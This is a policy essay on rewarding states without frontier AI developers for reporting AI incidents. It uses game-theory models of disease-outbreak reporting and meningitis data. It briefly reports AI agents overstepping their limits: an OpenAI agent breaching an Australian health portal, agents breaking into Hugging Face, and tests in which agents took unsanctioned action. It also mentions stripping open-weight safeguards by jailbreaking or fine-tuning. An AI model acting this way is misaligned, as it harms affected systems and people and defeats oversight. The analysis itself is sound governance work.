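# Inducing non-frontier states to report incidents involving deployed or open-weight AI models

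## Incidents in states that do not lead AI development

Under proposals for reporting AI incidents between governments, a government that learns of serious harm from an AI system, or of a close call, would warn other governments or an international body. The plan furthest along concerns the United States and China, where the developers of the most capable models are based. But people use AI models almost everywhere, so a dangerous event can begin in a country that builds none of the leading ones. That country's government may prefer to stay silent, because a warning can damage its trade or reputation or cause it to lose access to advanced chips. One possible remedy comes from public health, where countries that report outbreaks or share pathogen samples are promised help or vaccines in return. A similar bargain for AI would offer computing power, access to advanced models, or help stopping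 an incident or keeping it from spreading. Whether this would lead more governments to report depends partly on whether they would know an incident had happened.

In 2026 Australia, which hosts no leading developer, said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. (An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, often online.) More broadly, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI Incident Database, a public register that recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues caution that such registers are incomplete. This one also includes alleged harms, so part of the rise may come from closer attention. They also observe that much AI policy in the countries they study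 aims to secure a fair share of AI's benefits, through computing power, skills and models that work in local languages, and that many governments find this more pressing than risk. If they are right, an offer of computing power would at least appeal to these governments.

### Which states

A non-frontier state is one, rich or poor, that hosts no developer of the most capable AI models. Schwab and colleagues classify a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with at least 10^26 computing operations by 30 July 2026. They take this threshold from Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and use published third-party estimates to judge whether each developer has reached it. France and Canada are the boundary cases because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models,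 but both fall below the threshold on estimated compute.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, and one large training run could move France or Canada into the frontier group without changing how either government would notice or handle an incident. The criterion does, however, capture a shared legal position. A government outside the frontier cannot regulate developers as they set a model's capabilities, and has to deal with models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it.

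Their term, "AI middle-power", is narrower than "non-frontier state". It covers only jurisdictions that also have some influence over how others deploy AI, through their markets, regional standing or regulatory activity. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile qualify alongside much richer countries. The states left out have, almost by definition, less regulatory influence, so a weakness found among middle-powers, such as the scarcity of binding rules, is probably worse there.

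### Three kinds of incident

Incidents in non-frontier states differ according to where the model runs and who has altered it.

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and people use it over a network. A hosted-model incident occurs when someone in the country misuses the model, or when the model acts there without authorization, as happened with the Australian portal. The provider, usually a foreign firm, holds the logs and can close an account or shut the system down. Such misuse may also build up from many small acts. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes how Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI, produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at the peak of one episode. Few of those images would individually have prompted a foreign ministry to act.

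Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which can add abilities or remove safeguards. A fine-tuning incident involves a model that someone in the country has altered in this way, such as a foreign model that a domestic company has adapted to a local language. These incidents can happen without malice. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small changes that standard evaluations often failed to flag.

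In an open-weight incident, someone in the country runs a model whose trained parameters, or weights, the developer has published. Anyone with enough computing power can run and alter such a model. The user needs no account with the developer, and the developer holds no logs. Many local fine-tunes start from open weights, so an incident could fit both categories. It counts as a fine-tuning incident if a domestic firm has retrained the model. If the firm instead used a foreign provider's fine-tuning service, the provider still runs the model and can switch it off.

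### What open weights change

Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones, because developers who publish weights often keep back the training data and much of the code. Outsiders can then use and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for safety because, once they are public, anyone can copy and redistribute them indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall them. Users can also bypass the built-in safeguards, either with crafted prompts (jailbreaking) or by fine-tuning the model on new data, which Özcan and colleagues describe as taking minimal cost and effort. Licences are a weak defence. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted them anyway.

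If a government reports an incident with a hosted model, the provider abroad can act on the report at the source. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model. Other states can still patch the systems that the model attacked and watch for the same misuse at home, and the sites that distribute a particularly dangerous version can remove it, which slows its spread but does not end it. A report about an open-weight model may therefore help neighbouring states as much as one about a hosted model, but help the reporting country less.

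How serious open-weight incidents can become depends on how far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. Özcan and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate of roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. That range is a rough guide at best. Epoch expected the gap to close rapidly, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to the leading closed models in 2025, but Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The AI Security Institute reported nineteen such events. If the 2024 range still held, open-weight models would show comparable abilities at some point between December 2026 and May 2028. They would do so sooner if the gap closed faster, and a range like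 this cannot predict when a particular ability will appear.

An open model's popularity is a limited guide to how much danger it poses. In mid-2025, Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, held more than 200,000 text-generation models, and five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But some of the ten were about 400 times larger than others, and the small ones are probably much less dangerous.

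### Incidents that merit a warning

Most AI failures do not concern other states, and if a government reported all of them, other states would soon ignore its reports. Gomez and colleagues, a team from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, propose eight criteria for sorting them, which an assessor applies in order. The first two filter out events in which AI was not a causal factor and events in an excluded domain, such as military use. The third is a list of immediate triggers, namely help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control over a model. The assessor then checks whether the incident belongs to a pattern with a common root cause, what type of harm has occurred and how severe it is on a five-level scale, whether containment needs several countries, whether the damage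 is irreversible and has effects elsewhere, and whether a near miss has exposed a flaw that others share.

The result is one of three outcomes. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents.

| Outcome | What should follow | Main conditions | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | International coordination | An immediate trigger, or severity level 4 or 5 with spread across borders | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with AI help; mass deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian-funded influence campaign; poisoning of model data |
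| Alert | Information sharing or support for capacity | A revealing near miss, or relevance across borders without that severity | An exposed database on an agent platform; strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent |
| Discard | No international response | No causal role for AI, an excluded domain, or no trigger met | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting; a credible risk signal that nobody escalated |

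Both "escalate" and "alert" incidents would merit a report from one government to others. The "alert" category already includes support for capacity, so a reporting country could receive help under the scheme.

The immediate triggers apply before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* justifies this on the grounds that there is little time to intervene and no single actor can see the whole path from risk to harm. For example, a developer may learn that thieves have copied its weights but never find out what they did with them. An assessor can discard a case only if it fails one of the first two filters or meets no later trigger. Even a case like the alleged ricin plot therefore drops out unless someone can establish what AI contributed, which is hard for a government with few investigators.

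The triggers also fit hosted models better than open ones. Weight theft cannot apply when the weights are already public, and loss of developer control is not a useful trigger because the developer gives up control of an open-weight model at release. For an open-weight incident in Kenya or Chile, help with CBRN weapons is therefore the only immediate trigger. Any other incident must cause severe harm or qualify as a near miss, which leads to an alert at most. A version for non-frontier states would work better if it referred to the operator's control, so that an open-weight agent that escapes the people running it counts from the start.

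Slow harms pose a different problem because they are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. Such a condition is always present across borders, so any warning it triggered would be permanent. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate instead. A system of warnings between governments seems better suited to discrete events.

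The test covered only ten cases, which the team chose and assessed against its own criteria in a walkthrough. It shows that the scheme can sort known incidents and where it has difficulty, but not how officials would use it in the first days of an unclear event.

### Duties between governments

The International Health Regulations require states to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a novel influenza that passes between humans. Gomez and colleagues took their immediate triggers from this list.

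There appears to be no general duty on states to warn other countries about AI incidents, so for most non-frontier states such warnings are voluntary. The EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, for example, require companies to notify the authorities that oversee them, but leave open whether those authorities then tell anyone abroad. The European Union is the most likely exception, since its members share a single AI law and common institutions to oversee it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a 2024 treaty, would be a poor basis for a wider duty. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, and Schwab and colleagues note that five were Latin American and the rest were high-income members of the OECD, with none from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers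 in 2025, after the text was final.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The closest thing to a standing arrangement between governments is a bilateral one between the two frontier states. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, keeping chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, both governments announced an agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both texts. The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council used the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI". The two governments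 also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November.

Neither government has made much public about how the channel would work. The White House gave no starting date and left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents. Public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published on 17 November. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent afterwards described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that involve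 AI, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That understanding concerns weapons, not the incident channel, which seems still to be in preparation as of late November 2026.

Analysts who spoke to VOA expected dramatic incidents to be the first triggers. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group named an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to systems in either country, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution cited an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring its companies to report serious incidents. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin raise the same objection in a commentary carried by the Slovenian newspaper Delo, arguing that the channel depends on information that the leading companies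 in both countries do not currently provide.

Washington and Beijing need the channel mainly so that neither mistakes a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. A non-frontier state that reports an incident wants help, or wants to spare its neighbours, and it is not part of that channel. Australia, whose health portal an American agent entered, would have to find another way to raise the alarm.

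## When a government gains by reporting

The case for rewarding governments that warn others about AI incidents, by analogy with the exchange of pathogen samples for vaccines, has five premises:

1. The government knows about the incident.
2. Other states need what it knows.
3. Reporting costs the government something.
4. Others can offer it something worth more than that cost.
5. The government gets the offer only if it reports.

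Offering a government a reward for reporting an incident is sometimes ineffective or unnecessary. A government that never noticed the incident cannot report it, whatever the reward. If the foreign provider or the victims have already raised the alarm, the government's report adds little. If reporting has no downside for the government, it would have reported without the reward. And a benefit it would receive either way gives it no reason to report, however generous the benefit is.

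Many non-frontier governments lack the computing power and advanced models they want. Frontier states already have both, so others are less likely to have something valuable enough to offer them in exchange for reporting incidents. China is a partial exception because American export controls limit its supply of the best chips, which the United States could offer. But the two countries can also trade warnings for warnings, since each has reason to fear the other's accidents.

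### Samples and notifications

In public health, notifying the World Health Organization (WHO) of an outbreak is separate from sharing pathogen samples, which laboratories elsewhere can use to identify the strain and develop a vaccine. Governments sometimes do one without the other. Laxminarayan and Malani (2006), in an early draft of *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, observed that China was reporting H5N1 bird flu faster than it had reported SARS, though not from every province, but was slow to share the blood samples that vaccine developers needed. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in a later draft, added that Indonesia, where 63 people had died of bird flu, was also delaying samples.

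A government has more bargaining power when sharing a sample than when giving a warning. It physically controls the sample and can withhold it until it likes the terms. A warning loses value by the day. Nobody can judge its worth before hearing it, and by then the government has given it away. A reward for warnings therefore has to be on offer before the incident happens.

An AI incident report is much closer to a notification than to a shared pathogen sample. In an open-weight incident, the model is the nearest equivalent of the pathogen, and anyone can already download it. Other states don't know that someone has used it to do something dangerous, or how. In a hosted-model incident, the provider has the weights and logs, and the affected government mainly contributes what it saw on its own territory.

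Sometimes a government does hold material that other states would want to study, such as a model that a domestic firm fine-tuned but did not publish, or the recovered code and instructions that controlled an agent. It could then bargain much as Indonesia did. But most warnings would not involve such material, so the exchange of samples for vaccines is a poor guide to whether rewards would produce warnings. A better guide is how governments behaved when reporting an outbreak became more or less attractive. For example, *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) linked changes in meningitis reporting to vaccination rules for the pilgrimage to Mecca and to a later scheme that supplied vaccines.

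### The reporting decision as a game

Reporting a disease outbreak can be very expensive. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food, and Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism. According to Laxminarayan and Malani's 2006 draft, this was far more than the epidemic cost the country in health and productivity.

*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) analyses the choice of whether to report as a signalling game, in which one player has information that the others lack and the others draw conclusions from what that player reveals. The government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. The paper's 2007 draft sets out the moves of the country, WHO, and the country's trading partners, who act as a group.

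1. WHO offers to pay for some of the country's disease surveillance, and the country decides how much to spend itself.
2. An outbreak occurs with some small probability. The more the country and WHO have spent, the more likely the country is to detect it, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before.
3. If a test is positive, the country decides whether to tell WHO.
4. If it does, WHO chooses how much medical aid to send. At the same moment, the trading partners choose how far to cut trade and travel.
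5. The outbreak either dies out or becomes an epidemic. Aid makes an epidemic less likely, and trade cuts reduce the number of deaths abroad.

Malani and Laxminarayan solve the game backwards. They work out how WHO and the trading partners will respond to a report, and then what the country will do if it expects that response. In the simplest version the country reports if

*cost of sanctions ≤ (chance of an epidemic without aid − chance with aid) × cost of an epidemic to the country*

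The right-hand side is the expected harm that aid prevents. In an invented example, an epidemic would do 200 units of harm to the country, and aid cuts its probability from 50% to 20%. Aid then prevents 60 units of expected harm. If sanctions would do 100 units of harm, the country does not report.

WHO has little power to change this answer. Once it hears of an outbreak, it will send as much aid as containment warrants, so it cannot credibly threaten to send less. Its surveillance payments do not help either, because the country has already received them by the time it decides whether to report.

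Help with containing an AI incident would probably work like medical aid, since the helpers also gain from stopping the incident. A donor can easily withhold computing power from a government that doesn't report, but it has less reason to provide it once the government has given its warning. A government may therefore trust a promise of containment help more than a promise of computing power.

#### Sanctions on countries that stay silent

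Trading partners know that surveillance misses outbreaks, so they sometimes cut trade with a country that has reported nothing. Malani and Laxminarayan call these preemptive sanctions. Their 2007 draft lists Vietnam's 2005 ban on poultry from 16 countries, imposed because of bird flu, among the measures that came before any outbreak in animals. American beef exports fell 80% after mad cow disease appeared in 2003, although no person had caught it.

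Such measures reduce the additional loss from reporting. If the country in the example already loses 50 because its partners are suspicious, it loses only another 50 by reporting, which is less than the 60 it gains from aid, so it reports. This is the reasoning behind one of the 2011 paper's main findings, that sanctions based on fear of an undetected outbreak encourage disclosure.

An AI equivalent would be a supplier that restricts sales to every country with weak oversight of AI, including those that have had no incident. Those countries could not easily clear themselves, because evidence that they had no incidents could be faked, as negative disease tests can be. Malani and Laxminarayan suggest that WHO could audit countries on request. The safest would volunteer, making the rest look riskier, and then the safest of the rest would volunteer too. Under certain conditions, only the riskiest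 country would remain unaudited. For this to work with AI, an auditor would have to establish how likely a country was to suffer an incident, which is much harder than checking laboratory results.

#### Better detection

More accurate disease tests may not lead to more reports. A positive result becomes more convincing, so trading partners impose harsher sanctions after a report. Silence also becomes more reassuring, so they ease preemptive sanctions. Both changes make reporting less attractive relative to silence. On the other hand, WHO sends more aid when it trusts the result, and the country suffers fewer false alarms. Malani and Laxminarayan cannot say in general which effects are larger, and they present the perverse result only as a possibility. In their 2007 draft, that result could even mean more deaths.

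They also argue that health agencies focus too much on finding every case and too little on avoiding false alarms. A country that reports an outbreak that never happened still suffers sanctions, and it gains nothing from aid because there is nothing to contain. When tests can give false alarms, a country reports a positive result only if outbreaks there are likely enough to make it believable.

False alarms could be common with AI incidents because a government may find the damage long before it can tell whether a model caused it. A ministry that blames a foreign model for an ordinary software failure would face the drawbacks of reporting and gain little. Tools that rule out AI involvement may therefore encourage reporting as much as tools that detect it. Governments still need better detection because they cannot report incidents they miss, but detection alone may not make them more willing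 to report.

#### Rumours and leaks

Informal surveillance means picking up outbreaks from news reports, leaks and rumours, which the government does not control. If rumours point to an outbreak that the government has not reported, trading partners impose sanctions anyway, which makes silence less attractive. But when rumours confirm a government's report, more accurate rumours also lead to harsher sanctions, so their overall effect in the 2007 draft is unclear. The 2011 conclusion is only that informal surveillance is less likely to discourage disclosure than better detection technology.

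The SARS outbreak shows how rumours can force a partial admission. Ge (2024), in *Empowered by Information*, recounts that a monitoring network alerted WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China in November 2002, and that the Chinese government dismissed WHO's request for details. After Hong Kong media reported an epidemic, WHO asked again on 10 February 2003. China then confirmed an outbreak with 305 cases and five deaths but insisted it was under control. WHO did not issue a global alert until 12 March.

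The victim of an AI incident may disclose it before the developer does. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face told the public before OpenAI published its own account. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, uses the case in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* to ask whether a Chinese laboratory would have disclosed such a breach. China's 2025 rules require firms to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville concludes that developers and victims are both less reliable sources in China.

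#### Where the model fits AI badly

Malani and Laxminarayan assume that WHO offers the rewards, trading partners impose the penalties, and the two cannot coordinate. For AI, the United States controls many of the rewards and penalties. It can offer or withhold chips and access to models, so it could promise both to reward a government that reports and not to punish it. In this respect, an AI scheme might have an easier task than WHO.

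The game is also played only once, and the country cannot affect how likely an outbreak is. In reality, governments deal with each other repeatedly, so a donor that breaks its promise to one will find it harder to persuade others. A government can also make AI incidents more or less likely through its rules, and the prospect of help may make it less careful.

### A rule for one government

A simpler rule extends the game to cover inducements. A government reports if

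*b + h + q·s > r*

Here *b* is the conditional benefit, which the government receives only if it reports, *h* is the harm it avoids through outside help, and *r* is the reporting cost. If it stays silent, *q* is the chance of exposure and *s* is the loss it would suffer if exposed. A government that reports gains *b* and *h* but bears *r*. Staying silent carries an expected loss of *q·s*, which counts in favour of reporting. All the quantities must be in the same unit and reflect how the government itself values them.

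Suppose, using invented numbers, that reporting costs a government 100, outside help would prevent 30 in harm, and exposure after staying silent would cost 150. If the chance of exposure is 0.3, silence has an expected cost of 45. Reporting avoids that cost and the 30 in harm, a total of 75, so the conditional benefit must be worth more than 25 for the government to gain. If the chance of exposure is only 0.1, the expected cost of silence falls to 15 and the conditional benefit must exceed 55. The table adds two variations.

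| Invented case | *r* | *h* | *q·s* | *b* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure fairly likely (*q* = 0.3) | 100 | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| Exposure unlikely (*q* = 0.1) | 100 | 30 | 15 | 55 |
| Exposure unlikely, but partners promise a milder reaction | 70 | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| Exposure as likely as not (*q* = 0.5) | 100 | 30 | 75 | No benefit needed |

With these numbers, each rise of ten percentage points in the chance of exposure reduces the reward needed by 15. Without any reward, the government would report once that chance passed about 47%. Lowering the reporting cost by 30 has the same effect as raising the reward by 30, and it may be easier for a state whose own reaction is what the government fears.

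#### Benefit and outside help

A data centre that a country would have received anyway, under an aid programme or a trade deal, adds nothing to *b*. Similarly, other states may help even if they learn of the incident from someone else, in which case *h* is only the difference between early and late help.

The help may also never come. *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies* (Saak and Hennessy, 2016) describes local health agencies that notify a higher authority partly to ask for resources, which that authority may be unable to provide. A small country that reports an AI incident could face the same problem. If it expects help only half the time, *h* falls by half. For an open-weight incident, *h* is likely to be low in any case.

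Governments also differ in how much they value protection from harm. The 2006 draft includes one term for how little a government cares about its population's welfare and another for how heavily it discounts the future. A government that scores high on both gains little from preventing an epidemic next year, even if its citizens would gain a great deal. It may still want chips now, so a benefit conditional on reporting could persuade it when outside help would not.

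#### Exposure

Exposure probably harms a government more than reporting does, because a government that other states catch hiding an incident suffers much of what it feared from reporting and also loses their trust. In the example, the 150 could be the same 100 plus another 50 for the concealment. Staying silent would then offer only a chance of avoiding the 100.

Formal penalties are unlikely to add much to *s*. Laxminarayan and Malani argued in 2006 that WHO can prove concealment only once an outbreak has become an epidemic, when the country has already suffered so much that a penalty would hardly matter. This argument is weaker for AI. If someone uses a model in one country to attack hospitals in another, the first country may be unharmed, so a penalty for concealing the attack would still hurt it.

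But a penalty requires a rule. Schwab and colleagues regard a firm's reporting duty as unenforceable unless it has an addressee, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. Most non-frontier states have no duty to warn other governments, so a state exposed for not reporting would lose mainly goodwill and perhaps access to technology.

The chance of exposure depends on the type of incident. The foreign provider of a hosted model may discover an incident from its logs, although it could have its own reasons to keep quiet. An open-weight model leaves no such logs abroad, so exposure depends on victims, investigators or the people responsible. Because exposure is less likely and outside help is worth less, a government would need a larger reward to report an open-weight incident. This raises *b* for the incidents that other states are least able to detect themselves.

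### What a report might cost

A government that reports an AI incident could plausibly face tighter limits on chips, friction with the state that supplied the model, lost investment, and blame. The evidence for these effects is mostly indirect.

*Chip export restrictions.* The United States controls exports of its most advanced AI chips on security grounds. A government might fear that admitting to dangerous use at home would make Washington less willing to allow sales to it. This is a conjecture based on the purpose of the controls, and no documented case of a government losing chips after reporting an AI incident supports it. Bessent left export controls out of the proposal to China, which shows that officials can separate the two subjects, but this does not protect a smaller country.

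Such a reaction is also harder to justify than trade cuts during an outbreak. Those cuts can keep a disease out, which is one reason Laxminarayan and Malani (2009), in *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, do not recommend limits on sanctions. They instead favour more valuable medical assistance, and perhaps payments to offset a country's losses. Refusing chips to Chile would not stop an open-weight model already running elsewhere, so the supplier could promise not to retaliate with little loss of safety.

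*Friction with the supplier state.* A report about a foreign model may embarrass the country it came from. The best evidence concerns Beijing's wish to control information. Colville says the Chinese developer Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model, all of which the company said were already public. Z.ai later removed the list, and its website now says it will publish future findings through state databases. A government that warned others about a Chinese model could be releasing information that Beijing would prefer to handle itself. This shows a motive for friction, but not that any state has punished another for a warning.

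The prospect of friction did not stop Australia from publicly attributing the breach of its health portal to an OpenAI agent. But Australia was the victim and is a close ally of the United States. A poorer country with weaker ties, or one where the attack began, could expect a less sympathetic response.

*Lost investment.* Peru's losses show how quickly markets can react to a disease report, but the analogy with AI is loose. Buyers avoided Peruvian food because it might carry cholera, whereas misuse of a model does not make a nearby data centre more dangerous. Investors might worry about sudden new rules or the competence of the authorities, but no AI case supports the guess that these worries would cost a country much.

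Fear of blame may discourage governments from reporting, though the closest evidence is about companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, argues that neither pressure from insurers nor voluntary reporting systems will persuade developers to share near-misses that could damage their reputation, so it expects that governments will have to require some disclosure. Nobody can require the same of a sovereign government. Ministers also have reputations to protect, and the blame is likely to be worst when a state agency or a prominent domestic company caused the incident. Near-misses are a particular problem because nobody has been hurt, and a government that keeps quiet may never have to explain itself.

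The size of these costs probably depends on a government's relations with other states. In Ge's (2024) model of disease reporting, the international community can respond to an outbreak with aid, bans, or both. Countries with close political and economic ties to the international community receive more aid and fewer bans, because disruption there also hurts the countries that would impose the bans. They therefore report willingly. Isolated countries expect strong bans and little aid, so they conceal outbreaks unless WHO can publish the information without their consent, a power it gained when its members revised the International Health Regulations in 2005. When WHO has this power, an isolated government in the model expects bans whether or not it reports, and it prefers to report first because contradicting WHO carries a small penalty.

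If AI follows the same pattern, an ally of the United States would have a low *r* and a high *h* and might need no reward. An isolated state would need a large one, but the United States would be most reluctant to send advanced chips to such a state. An international body with the authority to publish AI incidents could raise *q* for isolated states without giving them anything, but none appears to have that authority now.

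### From willingness to reports

The rule covers a single decision by a government that already knows about an incident. Over a year, the number of warnings that other states could expect from a country is

*expected reports = incidents × chance of detection × chance of willingness*

where the chance of willingness is the share of detected incidents that the government would choose to report. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 20 incidents a year that merit a warning, detects a fifth of them and is willing to report half of those. Other states then receive two reports. A reward that raises willingness to 90% brings the figure to 3.6, and even a perfect reward could not bring it above four. If the country instead detected 60% of its incidents, with no change in willingness, it would report six.

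The two chances also affect each other. In the 2007 draft, the more a country gains from reporting an outbreak, the more it invests in finding outbreaks, and a country that will not report has no reason to look. That last result does not fully hold for AI, because a government that discovers an attack can repair its own systems without telling anyone. Still, a good conditional benefit could raise detection as well as willingness to report, so the calculation above somewhat understates the value of rewards.

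Outside funding for surveillance can also discourage reporting. Laxminarayan and Malani found in 2006 that such funding mainly replaces what a country would have spent itself, and that better detection may make reporting more costly. They also summarised separate work in 2009 in which countries invested less in surveillance for diseases that spread very fast or very slowly, because early discovery helped them less. An AI agent that finishes its attack within hours would be a similar case, since even a prompt report could come too late for outside help to do much good at home.

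## How penalties and aid affected the reporting of disease outbreaks

The signalling model predicts that governments will report fewer outbreaks when a report brings penalties and more when it brings help. Meningitis in Africa allows a fairly direct test, because a penalty for reporting it and then a reward were introduced within ten years.

### Meningitis reports from 54 countries

Meningococcal meningitis, a bacterial infection, causes epidemics in sub-Saharan Africa every 5 to 12 years. In 1988, after an outbreak during the previous year's Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia made vaccination compulsory for pilgrims. The vaccine cost $55, more than many travellers from affected countries could afford. Enforcement was loose, but Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was endemic. An African government that reported cases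 therefore risked stricter enforcement against its own pilgrims.

After another large epidemic in 1996, WHO formed the International Coordinating Group (ICG) on Vaccine Provision for Epidemic Meningitis Control, which rewarded reporting with subsidised vaccine. To qualify, a country had to show that weekly cases in the affected districts were above an epidemic threshold, which meant disclosing its case numbers. The scheme distributed close to 30 million doses.

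Laxminarayan and colleagues collected the meningitis case counts that 54 African countries reported to WHO between 1966 and 2002. They counted a country as reporting in a given year if it declared at least one case. Their estimates use only the years from 1980, for which they also had measles figures, and they used the earlier years to identify which countries usually had many cases. They compared 1980–1987, before the Saudi rule, with 1989–1995, when only the rule applied, and 1997–2002, when vaccine was also on offer. They left out 1988 and 1996 because the policies began partway through those years.

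The outcome is the change in a country's status from one year to the next: 1 if it started reporting, −1 if it stopped, and 0 if nothing changed. Averaged across countries, this gives the yearly change in the share that report. A fixed-effects regression gives each country its own baseline, which removes lasting differences between countries, such as the quality of their health services. The regression also estimates how far the trend shifted in each later period. Measles serves as the control. If African health ministries had become worse at reporting in general after 1988 and better after 1996, measles reports should show the same pattern.

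The table gives the estimated shifts relative to 1980–1987, in percentage points a year, with standard errors in brackets.

| What the regression covers | Saudi rule, 1989–1995 | Vaccine scheme, 1997–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis, all 54 countries | −5.0 (1.7) | +6.2 (1.8) |
| Measles, all 54 countries | −1.6 (1.3) | −0.4 (1.0) |
| Meningitis relative to measles | −3.4 (2.1) | +6.6 (2.0) |
| Meningitis, countries more than 1% Muslim | −5.4 (1.7) | +5.3 (1.9) |
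| Meningitis, other countries | −2.4 (5.9) | +13.5 (5.0) |

Meningitis reporting had almost no trend before 1988. If the estimated rates held throughout, about 19 of the 54 countries, net, stopped reporting it between 1989 and 1995, and about 20 started between 1997 and 2002. Measles reporting did not shift detectably in either period. Relative to measles reporting, the rise in meningitis reporting after 1996 is slightly larger, but the fall after 1988 is smaller and significant only at the 10% level. A simpler rank test also gives stronger evidence that the reward had an effect (p = 0.04 against the years before the Saudi rule) than that the penalty did (p = 0.09).

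The fall also looks larger in countries with Muslim populations, as one would expect if the pilgrimage mattered, but the estimate for the comparison group is far too imprecise to show a difference. Judging by the number of observations, that group contains only six countries.

#### Which countries changed

Most of the change in reporting came from countries with little meningitis. The 21 countries of the "meningitis belt" have a history of epidemics and averaged four and a half times as many cases in 1966–1979 as the rest of Africa. Few of them stopped reporting after 1988. Outside the belt, the number of reporting countries dropped sharply and then jumped after 1996. Laxminarayan and colleagues attribute this difference to credibility, since nobody would believe a country with a long record of epidemics if it suddenly declared no cases, while a country that usually had few could do so without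 arousing suspicion.

A waning epidemic could also explain the fall, since the number of reporting countries peaked in 1987, the year of the Hajj outbreak. Countries with few cases would have reached a true zero first, while those with thousands would still have had some to declare. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that if vaccination had reduced the disease, the countries with the most cases should also have reported less often. This is weak support, because a yes-or-no measure hardly registers a fall from 2,000 cases to 1,000. They acknowledge that annual figures hide seasons, climate and outbreaks that last several years. They repeated the analysis with two-year changes and found much the same.

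The rise in reporting after 1996 is harder to attribute to causes other than aid, since more vaccine should mean fewer cases and so fewer countries with any to report. The main rival explanation is that WHO introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis at the same time, and this improved reporting on its own. Laxminarayan and colleagues argue that better procedures should have mattered most inside the meningitis belt, yet the rise was larger outside it. But belt countries had less room to improve, since about 82% of them were already reporting in an average year in 1966–1979, against 65% of countries elsewhere. The new method could therefore account for part of the rise.

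The study separates countries' willingness to report from their ability to do so by following the same countries as the consequences of reporting changed. New Saudi visa rules or a donor's offer of vaccine do not make laboratories lose the ability to recognise meningitis while they can still recognise measles. The study cannot rule out the effect of some other change specific to meningitis, such as the epidemic cycle or the new WHO method, and Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that observational work of this kind does not prove causation. They also suggest that incentives will matter more in the long run than help with surveillance, but this is conjecture because they did not compare the two.

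### Inability or unwillingness

Catherine Worsnop, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, found in *Concealing Disease* (2019) that unwillingness, as well as inability, delays states' reports of outbreaks. She used a dataset that codes how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to test the more common explanation, that governments find out late, against the alternative that they prefer to wait. She concluded that better surveillance is critical but may not be sufficient, and that policy also has to reduce the economic and political harm that reporting causes.

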